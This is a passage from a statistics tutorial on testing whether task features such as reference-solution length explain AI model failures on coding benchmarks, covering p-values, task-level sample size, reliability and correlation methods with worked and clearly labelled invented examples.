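# Testing whether task features explain why AI models fail on a benchmark

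## The question, the data and a study that shows the difficulties

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each answer. In coding benchmarks, the model writes a program, and the rule is usually whether the program passes a set of tests. Developers publish the share of tasks passed as a single score. Readers can use this score to rank models, but it doesn't show which tasks a model failed or what those tasks had in common.

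Analysts look for a task feature that correlates with failure. A task feature is a measurable property of a task that is fixed before any model attempts it, such as the length of the problem statement or the number of lines in the reference solution (the correct answer that the benchmark's makers supply). If a feature tracked failure closely, benchmark makers could use it to estimate how hard a new task is without paying for model runs, and developers would have some idea of what is difficult for their models.

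Software engineering researchers have studied this question at very different scales. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) computed 54 features for 45,769 tasks that require an AI agent to fix a reported problem in existing code. Given one task that the agent solved at least once and one that it never solved, their best model picked the easier task about 86% of the time, relying mostly on how scattered the required edits were and how large the code base was. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) used 151 features and 2,594 tasks, and tested their predictions on benchmarks not used for fitting. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings of the same tasks match on a scale from -1 to 1, was between 0.476 and 0.621.

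Even a real correlation has exceptions. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports a correlation of magnitude 0.38 between the size of the required edit and difficulty, but it also reports 12 tasks that no agent solved even though each needs ten changes or fewer in a single file.

Most analysts have a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, or a hard subset of one, rather than 45,769 tasks. They also have a list of features that are easy to compute. When they correlate each feature with failure, they often find a weak correlation with a p-value near 0.05, which is hard to interpret.

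### The table behind every such analysis

The data always form a table with one row per task and one column per model, where each cell records a pass or a fail. Each task feature has its own additional column. An attempt is one run of one model on one task. In the simplest design, each pass/fail cell holds the result of a single attempt. Here is an invented example with five tasks, six models and one feature.

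| Task | Lines in reference solution | A | B | C | D | E | F | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0/6 = 0.00 |
| 2 | 9 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 15 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 4 | 22 | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 5 | 40 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 5/6 = 0.83 |

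The last column is the failure rate, which Lee and colleagues define as the number of agents that failed a task divided by the number that tried it. A missing run therefore does not count as a failure.

A model's score is the number of passes in its column. Model A passes all five tasks and model F passes one. A task's failure rate is the share of fails in its row. A leaderboard reports only the column totals, and nobody can recover the rows from those. This is one reason why *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish results for each task. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 benchmark items. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a similar collection at Stanford, lists 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks. Analysts can now often download the results they need to build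 such a table.

Someone has to choose what each cell records, though. For example, the table on AIMS's *ALE-Bench* page has 102 models as rows and 40 programming problems as columns. The problems are optimization contests, where one program can score better than another, but the table records only whether each program was accepted. This makes the failure rate easy to compute but discards how well the accepted programs scored.

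Another choice is whether to count models or attempts. Al-Haque and Johnson studied a single model that attempted each task up to eight times, 4.8 on average, so their outcome is a share of attempts. The model passed 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, failed 32.5% on every attempt, and had mixed results on only 17.7%.

A task's failure rate depends on which models were tested as well as on the task itself. Removing model F from the invented table would lower task 3's failure rate from 0.17 to zero. The ranking of tasks by failure rate can change less than the rates themselves. Lee and colleagues split 125 agent configurations, all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks, into earlier and later submissions and computed each task's failure rate separately for each half. The two resulting task rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.921.

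### Four terms, on five tasks

In the invented table, tasks with longer solutions mostly have higher failure rates. The Spearman correlation is 0.9, and it would be 1 if tasks 2 and 3 swapped failure rates. With only five tasks, though, a correlation this high can arise by chance, and the standard statistical vocabulary exists to deal with that possibility.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the analyst tests, usually that two things are unrelated. Here, it is that solution length is unrelated to failure rate. If that were true, all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways of assigning the five failure rates to the five tasks would be equally likely.

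The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions held. Here it can be found by counting, because the 120 possible orders are equally likely under the null hypothesis. One order matches the ranking by length perfectly, and four others, including the observed one, differ from it by a single swap of neighbours. These are the only five orders with a correlation of 0.9 or higher. A strong relation in the opposite direction would have been just as interesting, so the reverses of these five orders count too. The p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083.

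Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests all the "other assumptions" in that definition at once, including assumptions about how the analyst behaved. The figure of 0.083 is valid only if, for example, nobody tried a dozen features on these five tasks and then kept solution length because it gave the best result.

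A significance threshold is a cut-off for the p-value, nearly always 0.05. Analysts call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below the cut-off. The invented result has a p-value of 0.083, so it is not significant. With five tasks, only a perfect ordering, forwards or backwards, can be significant at 0.05, because its p-value is 2/120, or 0.017. Greenland and colleagues point out that the threshold is supposed to be part of a study's design, chosen before anyone sees the data, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data.

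The 0.05 threshold is a convention. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace it to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who at first proposed it as a rough mark for results that deserve further attention. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a stricter rule, set in advance, that would limit how often researchers reject a true null hypothesis in the long run. Present practice mixes the two ideas. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, open with the statistician George Cobb's complaint that the convention is circular, since colleges teach 0.05 because scientists use it, and scientists use it because their colleges taught it.

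The correlation of 0.9 in the invented table estimates how strong the relation is, which a p-value does not measure directly. Another five tasks of the same kind would give a different estimate, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For a Spearman correlation of 0.9 on five tasks, a standard approximation (a crude one with so few tasks) gives a 95% interval from about -0.17 to 0.996. The data are thus compatible with an almost perfect relation, no relation, or a slight negative relation. Greenland and colleagues explain that the interval can be read as the set of all values that a test with a 0.05 threshold would not reject. The interval includes zero, which is consistent with a p-value above 0.05.

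The 95% means that if analysts repeatedly drew fresh sets of tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the assumptions held. It does not mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between -0.17 and 0.996. Most people find this distinction difficult. Lytsy and colleagues describe a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval. All six were false, but only about 2% of respondents marked them all as false.

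### The four-benchmark study

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) carries out this kind of analysis on four well-known coding benchmarks. The five-page paper, called the four-benchmark study here, appears in the proceedings of AIware, a software conference held in Seoul in November 2025. It is a good example because its design is simple and analysts often get results like these.

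The researchers had six large language models attempt each of 865 tasks once. This gave 5,190 results, in a table with one row per task and one column per model. A task's failure rate can therefore take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6.

The study examined whether models fail on tasks where the correct code is complicated. It computed six features from each task's reference solution. All six measure static complexity, meaning properties that a program can calculate from the code without running it. The number of lines is the simplest example. Because the features describe the reference solution rather than the models' code, their values were fixed before any model started.

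Then, for each benchmark separately, they related each feature to the failure rate using Spearman correlation and linear regression. Linear regression fits a straight line that predicts the failure rate from the feature. It gives an R-squared, the share of the variation in failure rate that the line accounts for, and a p-value for the null hypothesis that the line is flat. With six features and four benchmarks, they analyzed 24 feature-benchmark pairs with each method.

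| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of task | Reported relation between complexity and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | Short Python functions, written from a description | Nothing significant |
| MBPP | 378 | Entry-level Python exercises | Nothing significant |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | Problems from programming competitions | R-squared up to 0.32, p below 0.000001 |
| BCB-Hard | 148 | Harder tasks that call on several software libraries | R-squared about 0.14 to 0.15, p about 0.07 to 0.09 |

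Sharifloo and colleagues grouped the tasks in each benchmark by how many of the six models failed them. All six models passed 318 of the 378 tasks in MBPP (84%), whereas all six failed 76 of the 148 tasks in BCB-Hard (51%).

These ties in failure rate limit what any feature could explain. The 318 easy MBPP tasks all have the same failure rate, even though their reference solutions differ in length and intricacy, so there is no variation in failure among them for a feature to explain. Any evidence MBPP offers about failure has to come from how the other 60 tasks differ from these 318 or from one another. The 76 BCB-Hard tasks that every model failed are also tied. Some may be far harder than others, but each has six failures out of six, so the results can't distinguish them.

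Only LiveCodeBench gives a clear result. The best of the six features accounts for almost a third of the variation in failure rate, and its p-value is below one in a million, so the result is very hard to attribute to chance. On BCB-Hard, the fitted lines account for roughly a seventh of the variation, and the p-values are slightly above the usual threshold for significance. On HumanEval and MBPP, no feature reached significance.

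These results don't clearly show whether complexity explains failure. They suggest that it does on one benchmark and that it may on another, but on two others no result passed the test. The paper's abstract mentions that the researchers investigated complexity but doesn't say whether it explains failure. It lists four recurring weaknesses of the models and some common complications in the tasks. The researchers had also gone through 114 of the failed tasks by hand.

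The six models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024 and 2025. Models have since become much better at coding. On September 1, 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard, which covers a larger edition of the benchmark, was 90.52%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 59.67% without its extended reasoning mode, GPT-4o scored 43.44% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.34%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. The four-benchmark study is therefore worth reading for its statistics but is a poor guide to which tasks today's models fail.

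It is unclear whether the study's sample size should be counted as 5,190 attempts, 865 tasks, or only the 148 or so tasks of the benchmark under discussion. Another method might have given a different answer, because the failure rate has only seven possible values and many tasks are tied. With only six attempts behind each rate, an R-squared of 0.15 is hard to call small or large. The figures for BCB-Hard are also puzzling, because an R-squared of that size over 148 tasks would normally come with a much smaller p-value.

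An analyst who finds a p-value of 0.08 could report a weak relation, a hint of one, or none, and this choice may influence readers more than the number does. With 24 pairs of feature and benchmark, a few p-values might be low by chance even if complexity were unrelated to failure on every benchmark. The results on HumanEval and MBPP could mean that complexity is unimportant there, or only that those benchmarks could not have revealed its influence. If the relation on LiveCodeBench is real, it could exist because complex code makes models fail or because difficult problems tend to have complex solutions.

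## Why the sample size is the number of tasks

Sharifloo and colleagues collected 5,190 results, but a claim about what makes BCB-Hard tasks difficult rests on that benchmark's 148 tasks. A reference solution has the same number of lines however many models attempt the task, so further runs measure the same 148 failure rates more precisely but add no new solutions to compare. For a question about task features, the task is therefore what statisticians call the unit of analysis, meaning the thing a study should count.

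Suppose an analyst counts attempts instead of tasks on a benchmark of ten tasks, numbered 1 to 10 without regard to difficulty. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the five odd-numbered ones are unlikely to be exactly as hard as the five even-numbered ones. Say a model's true failure rates average 55% on the odd tasks and 45% on the even ones. With ten attempts per task, an analyst who treats all 100 attempts as independent should expect a difference of ten points with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about ten points, which is unremarkable. With 1,000 attempts per task, the standard error falls to about one point. The same accidental difference is now about ten standard errors from zero, so the analyst wrongly concludes that odd numbers make tasks harder.

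### Test items are a sample too

Psychologists had this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. In a typical language experiment, a group of people respond to a list of words, and the researcher wants to draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Researchers used to treat the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as fixed, as if no other nouns or verbs existed. Edmund Coleman objected to this in 1964, and Herbert Clark named the mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that the words have to count as a sample because there are far too many possible words and sentences for any list to be exhaustive. No benchmark can include every possible programming task either, so its tasks also have to count as a sample.

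The same mistake occurs outside language research. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complain that social psychologists seldom allow for the sampling of their materials, such as photographs of faces, despite many warnings. DeBruine and Barr (2021), in *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation*, imagine a study in which participants rate faces to test whether people born on even-numbered days look more trustworthy. Any two small sets of faces will differ a little, and with enough raters that difference becomes significant. In a benchmark, tasks correspond to the faces and models to the raters, so the same happens with enough models, as it did for the odd and even tasks.

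The resulting errors can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave at least ten times as many false positives as they should. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) simulated brain-imaging studies with moderate differences between stimuli. Allowing for the sampling of stimuli cut the standardized effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The problem is worst with many participants and few stimuli, which corresponds to a small benchmark with many attempts per task.

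*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows that when everyone responds to the same stimuli, adding participants typically raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling below 100%. This ceiling depends on the stimuli and can be low.

An analyst can legitimately object that none of this matters if the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish between estimating an agent's pass rate on a fixed benchmark and estimating it over a wider population of tasks. On the fixed benchmark, enough attempts can make the uncertainty as small as the analyst likes. For the wider population, uncertainty remains even if the analyst knows the agent's exact success probability on every benchmark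 task, because the population contains other tasks.

The narrow claim may be enough for a leaderboard, but it does little to explain failure. If only these 148 tasks matter, the correlation between solution length and failure is a fixed property of them. With enough attempts, an analyst can measure it as precisely as they like, and it will almost never be exactly zero, so a significance test shows only whether they ran enough attempts. The correlation also gives no basis for predicting anything about a 149th task. Coleman thought many language studies would "have little scientific point" if their conclusions applied only to the materials used.

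One weakness of treating benchmark tasks as a sample is that nobody drew them at random. The LiveCodeBench tasks in the four-benchmark study are 175 problems released between January and April 2025, and BCB-Hard is a subset that its makers selected for difficulty. The population they represent can at best be described as "tasks like these". A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in random draws from that population, but not for error from an unrepresentative selection. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct for a poor task mix either.

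### What repeated attempts are worth

Two attempts on the same task tend to end the same way. The intraclass correlation measures the strength of this tendency. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks rather than between attempts on the same task, and it equals the correlation between two attempts on the same task. If it is 0, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of another, and if it is 1, all attempts on a task have the same result, so a second attempt adds no information.

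Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, estimated the intraclass correlation from 147,002 attempts by coding agents to resolve reported software issues. They had data for four combinations of a language model and an agent framework (the software that lets the model run commands and edit files), and the estimates were between 0.713 and 0.815. Another of their checks, on their main data set, illustrates how strong this is. They used the share of successes in half of the attempts on each task to predict the outcomes of the other half. A randomly chosen success had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure about 97% of the time.

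Treating attempts as independent overstates how much repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce the variance of an average pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu split this variance into a part that comes from differences between tasks and a part that comes from luck within tasks. More attempts per task shrink only the within-task part. If the intraclass correlation is 0.71 and a single result has a variance of 1, then 0.71 of that variance is between tasks and 0.29 is within them. Running eight attempts per task instead of one reduces the variance of a task's average from 1 to 0.71 + 0.29/8, or about 0.75, which is a reduction of only a quarter.

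The usual way to express this is as an effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information. For *m* attempts on a task, it is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation).

For eight attempts this gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.71) = 8 / 5.97, or about 1.3 independent attempts. Even unlimited attempts on one task are equivalent to only 1 / 0.71, or about 1.4. The formula holds for average failure rates and, to a good approximation, for correlations with any weak feature that is constant within a task.

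The largest of the four data sets has 67,074 attempts on 6,306 tasks (about 10.6 per task) and an intraclass correlation of 0.797. If every task had the same number of attempts, the formula would give an effective sample size of about 7,700, which is much closer to the number of tasks than to the number of attempts.

Treating attempts as independent also makes p-values too small. With eight attempts per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.71, the true standard error is √5.97, or about 2.4, times the one calculated under that assumption. A result that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, just enough for significance at 0.05, is really only 0.8 standard errors away. We calculate that a feature with no relation to failure would then come out significant about 42% of the time instead of 5%.

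Repeated attempts help more when the thing under study can vary within a task. To test whether a new prompt helps, an analyst can run the old and new prompts on every task and compare the results within each task, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. An analyst can't make this comparison for a task feature, because it is the same on every attempt at a task.

### Tasks that come in families

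Tasks can also resemble one another, because benchmark makers often write several versions of one problem or take many issues from the same code repository. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a study of small coding agents, Nguyen (2026) notes that results on tasks from the same repository are correlated. Because of this correlation, twenty related tasks, like twenty attempts at one task, provide less evidence than twenty unrelated tasks.

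In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, relate success on a task to the time skilled people need to complete it. They use this relation to estimate each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to a 2026 note by METR, the task suite has since grown to about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

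First, they weight each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then has a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4, which is a compromise between counting it as 16 tasks and counting it as one. The effective-sample-size formula gives the same result if tasks within the family have an intraclass correlation of 0.2, since 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4. For a family of four tasks, the two methods agree at a correlation of about 0.33. If tasks within a family are much more strongly correlated than this, they should have lower weights.

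Weights keep a large family from dominating the estimate, but they do not show how uncertain it is. For that, Kwa and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates the drawing of fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the data already in hand. Applied to the correlation between a feature and the failure rate, the hierarchical version works like this:

1. Draw as many families as the data contain, at random and with replacement, so that some families appear several times and others not at all.
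2. Within each drawn family, draw its tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw its attempts in the same way, and compute the failure rate.
4. Compute the correlation for this artificial data set, then start again from step 1.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the procedure 10,000 times for their estimates. The range of the middle 95% of the results serves as a 95% confidence interval. The redrawing has to start with families, because redrawing only the attempts would leave the same tasks in every artificial data set, and the interval would reflect only the luck of individual runs. But the right starting level depends on the question. Srinivasan and colleagues redrew whole repositories for results that compare different tasks, but redrew tasks when they compared attempts on the same task.

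METR's intervals are wide, often a factor of two in both directions, and METR says in its note that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a group of five long research tasks. Testing more models would not have averaged out this kind of error. As Kwa and colleagues point out, tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises the estimate for every model.

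The bootstrap is less reliable with few families, because it can only resample the families in the data. Nguyen had 18 to 20 repositories and used a variant meant for small numbers in a rule for deciding whether a changed agent was better than the old one. The rule allowed a 2.5% chance of a false positive. In simulations where the change had no average effect but broke a fifth of the repositories, the change passed between 7.5% and 8.4% of the time.

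### How noise in the failure rate limits any feature

Each task's failure rate is also an estimate, although the discussion so far has treated it as known. If three of six models fail a task, two or four might fail if the same six were run again or six others of similar quality were tested. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured failure rates that comes from real differences between tasks rather than chance.

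Educational testers have long calculated reliability for exams with right-or-wrong questions, using a formula known as KR-20, after Kuder and Richardson. To apply it to a benchmark, put the tasks in the place of the students and the models in the place of the exam questions. With *k* models, the formula is

reliability = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *S* / *V*).

*V* is the variance, across tasks, of the number of models that failed. *S* is what that variance would be if each model kept its overall failure rate but failed tasks independently of the other models. It is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the models, where *p* is the share of tasks that a model failed. If the models mostly fail the same tasks, *V* is much larger than *S*. Subtracting all of *S* removes too much, because *S* includes some real differences between tasks, and the factor *k* / (*k* − 1) corrects for this.

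Sharifloo and colleagues do not report reliability, so we calculated it from the counts they publish. On BCB-Hard, the six models failed 109, 102, 107, 107, 114 and 101 of the 148 tasks. For the first model, *p* is 109/148 = 0.736 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.194. The six values of *p*(1 − *p*) add up to 1.20. The numbers of tasks with zero to six failures were 14, 11, 9, 12, 11, 15 and 76, which gives a mean of 4.32 failures per task and a variance of 4.56. The reliability is therefore 6/5 × (1 − 1.20/4.56), or 0.88.

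The Spearman-Brown formula converts this reliability, *r*, into the reliability of a single model's results by dividing it by *k* − (*k* − 1)*r*. For BCB-Hard, this gives 0.88 / (6 − 5 × 0.88), or about 0.56.

| Benchmark | Variance of failures per task (*V*) | Variance if models failed independently (*S*) | Reliability, six models | Reliability, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
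| MBPP | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.15 | 1.43 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| BCB-Hard | 4.56 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

These reliability values limit the R-squared that a feature can be expected to reach. The measured failure rate is the true rate plus noise. Even a feature that equals each task's true failure rate can't predict the noise, so it accounts only for the share of variation that comes from true differences between tasks, which is the reliability. On BCB-Hard, the limit is 0.88 with these six models and 0.56 with only one of them. A particular sample can exceed the limit by luck.

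Noise lowers an imperfect feature's R-squared by the same proportion, so dividing the observed R-squared by the reliability roughly estimates its value without noise. The best R-squared on LiveCodeBench would rise from 0.32 to about 0.37, and the one on BCB-Hard from 0.15 to about 0.17. Noise in the failure rates therefore explains very little of why these values are low. It would matter far more in a study with a single model. With one attempt per task by one model on MBPP, an R-squared of 0.15 would be almost half of the maximum that noise allows.

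Noise in a feature weakens a correlation in the same way. The length of a reference solution is known exactly, but human completion time is not. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true completion time.

KR-20 treats the six models as a sample of models, so its estimate of noise includes each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. For a claim about only these six models, the reliability would be higher because only the luck of individual attempts would count as noise. One attempt per model isn't enough to separate that luck from the model's strengths and weaknesses. High reliability also doesn't mean that failure rates measure difficulty. Sharifloo and colleagues found BCB-Hard tasks with vague instructions and overly specific tests, where a model passes only if its guesses match what the tests expect. When all six models fail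 such a task, KR-20 counts their agreement as a real difference between tasks.

### When to add tasks and when to add models or attempts

Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, and the standard error of a weak correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of tasks multiplied by the reliability. For BCB-Hard with six models, this product is 148 × 0.88, or about 131. With an unlimited number of models, the reliability would be 1 and the product 148. Adding 20 tasks and keeping the six models would have the same benefit, since 168 × 0.88 is also about 148.

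Adding models helps more if the analyst starts with only one. The product is then 148 × 0.56, or about 83, and going from one model to six raises it as much as adding 86 tasks would. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models. Going from six to twelve would raise the reliability on BCB-Hard only from 0.88 to 0.94.

If new tasks took no effort to create, it would be best to run each one only once. The six models made 888 attempts on BCB-Hard. If one model had instead made one attempt at each of 888 similar tasks, the product would be about 495. In practice, tasks are usually scarce because someone has to write them and check their tests. A sensible order is to use every suitable task, add models or attempts until the reliability is around 0.8 or 0.9, and then put any remaining resources into new tasks.

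Whether to run more models or more attempts per model depends on the claim. Repeated attempts by one agent give a precise failure rate for that agent only. With an intraclass correlation of 0.71, eight attempts reach a reliability of 0.95. A claim about AI models in general needs several models, because one agent's results may not carry over to another. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two agent frameworks that used the same language model on 7,102 shared tasks, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.67. Noise explains some of the gap from a perfect correlation, but some tasks are probably harder in one framework than in the other.

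Extra attempts are also wasted on tasks whose outcome never changes. Nguyen ran an unchanged agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so the outcome varied between runs on only 35 tasks.

New tasks may add much less information if they come from families that the benchmark already covers. Nguyen simulated tests of an improved agent on a set of 72 tasks from 18 repositories and on a larger set of 200 tasks from 20 repositories. When the improvement was spread evenly, the larger set raised the chance of detecting it from about 60% to about 90%. When the improvement was confined to four repositories, the larger set raised the chance only from 16% to 25%.

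## Spearman correlation, linear regression and logistic models compared

Sharifloo and colleagues related each feature to failure in two ways, with a Spearman correlation and with a straight line. Other researchers use logistic regression, which models the odds of failure. These methods measure different kinds of relation, and on a small benchmark a single task can make them disagree. Suppose six models each attempt these ten invented tasks once:

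| Lines in reference solution | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that failed (of 6) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

### What each method measures

The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If *x* is the feature, *y* is the failure rate, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages, the formula is

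*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

A task adds to the top of the fraction if it is above average on both length and failure, or below average on both. Otherwise it subtracts. The bottom of the fraction keeps the result between -1 and 1. For the ten tasks, *r* is 0.71, and the p-value is about 0.02 under the null hypothesis that the correlation is zero.

Linear regression fits the line failure rate = *a* + *b* × lines. The slope *b* is how much the failure rate changes with each extra line of code, and it equals Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)². Here the fitted line is 0.350 + 0.0071 × lines, so ten more lines go with a rise of about seven percentage points. The null hypothesis is that the slope is zero. Because *b* and the Pearson correlation *r* have the same numerator, one is zero exactly when the other is, and the usual tests give the same p-value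 for both. The regressions in the four-benchmark study therefore also test the Pearson correlation.

The Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks instead of values, so the size of the gaps between values doesn't matter. Tied tasks share the average of their ranks. In the example, two tasks tie for the lowest rank because one model failed each, so both get 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The Spearman correlation is 0.28, with a p-value of about 0.44 under the null hypothesis that the ranks are uncorrelated.

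Logistic regression uses odds, the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. A failure rate of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a failure rate of 0.8 means odds of 4. With *p* as the probability of failure, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × lines.

Each extra line multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, *e* to the power *b*, called the odds ratio. Under the null hypothesis, *b* is zero and the odds ratio is 1. Fitting the model to the 60 results in the example gives a *b* of 0.053, so ten more lines multiply the odds by about 1.7.

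All these methods test for a relation that runs mainly in one direction. If models failed the shortest and longest tasks but passed those in between, each method could give a result near zero. *Beyond Pearson's Correlation* (Karch, Perez-Alonso and Bergsma) examines newer tests that can potentially detect relations of any shape.

### When one task decides the result

The 90-line task is responsible for nearly all of the apparent relation, as becomes clear when we leave it out.

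| Measure | All ten tasks | Without the longest task |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Linear regression, change in failure rate per ten lines | +7 points | +2 points |
| Logistic regression, change in odds of failure per ten lines | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The Pearson formula squares distances from the average, and the longest task accounts for 88% of the total squared variation in length. The fitted line therefore has to pass close to that task, where it predicts a failure rate of 0.99. The Spearman correlation uses only the task's rank as the longest of the ten, so it would be the same if the task's solution had 19 lines. The task still affects the Spearman correlation because it ranks highest on both length and failure, but it can't dominate the result.

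An analyst could also take logarithms of the lengths, which is common with skewed data. The Pearson correlation is then 0.64, with a p-value of about 0.046. That makes three defensible analyses of the same ten tasks, with p-values of 0.02, 0.046 and 0.44.

Whether to keep the longest task depends on why it is so long and why every model failed it. The reference solution might be simple but long because it contains a large table of constants, or a faulty test might reject every answer. In either case the task doesn't belong in the analysis, or needs correcting first. But if the solution really needs 90 lines and the tests are sound, this is the most informative task in the set. The other nine solutions are only 5 to 18 lines long, so without this task the analysis can only support a claim about short solutions.

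Even a sound 90-line task is only one task. It might also be the only one that involves dates, or the only one with a vague description, and the data can't separate these explanations from length. The best remedy is to find more tasks with solutions of 30 to 100 lines. If there are none, the analyst should describe the 90-line task and report the results with and without it.

De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, warn that removing outliers is subjective and that too much freedom to remove them leads to inflated effects and false positives. A rule for removal helps only if the analyst sets it without looking at how removal changes the correlation. For example, the analyst could check every task for faulty tests, rather than only the tasks that spoil the result.

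### Ties limit the Spearman correlation

A feature that differs for every task can't exactly match failure rates that are tied, as most are with only six models. Even if it orders the tasks perfectly, so that no task with a lower failure rate has a higher feature value, its Spearman correlation can only reach

√(1 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*) / (*n*³ − *n*)),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *t* is the size of each group of tied tasks. On MBPP, the groups contain 318, 45, 6, 2, 2, 3 and 2 tasks. The sum of *t*³ − *t* is 32,248,446, nearly all of it from the largest group, and *n*³ − *n* is 54,009,774. Dividing gives 0.597, and the square root of 1 − 0.597 is 0.63. We calculated the other ceilings in the same way from the counts that Sharifloo and colleagues publish.

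| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest tied group | Highest possible Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 378 | 318 | 0.63 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 0.82 |
| BCB-Hard | 148 | 76 | 0.93 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 43 | 0.98 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.4 would be almost two thirds of the maximum on MBPP but only about two fifths on LiveCodeBench, so finding that correlation on both does not show that the feature matters equally on both. These maximums are only a guide for features that have ties of their own, such as the number of recursive functions, which is zero for most tasks, because the true maximum then depends on how the feature's ties overlap with those in the failure rates.

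A correlation can still be significant despite the ceiling. If failure rates are shuffled at random among *n* tasks, the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation is 1 / √(*n* − 1), with or without ties. On MBPP this is about 0.05, so a correlation of roughly 0.10 would be significant.

Many textbooks give a formula for hand calculation, 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*³ − *n*), where *d* is the difference between a task's two ranks. It equals the Spearman correlation only when there are no ties. In the ten-task example the error is small, 0.29 instead of 0.28. On MBPP, we calculate that the formula would give about 0.30 instead of 0 for an untied feature with no relation to failure. Statistical software normally avoids this error by applying the Pearson formula to the averaged ranks.

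To compare benchmarks, an analyst can count only pairs of tasks with different failure rates and report how often the feature ranks them correctly. A feature that orders every such pair correctly scores 100%, however many tasks have the same failure rate. Al-Haque and Johnson reported 86% for their model on a measure of this kind.

### Failure rates can't go below 0 or above 1

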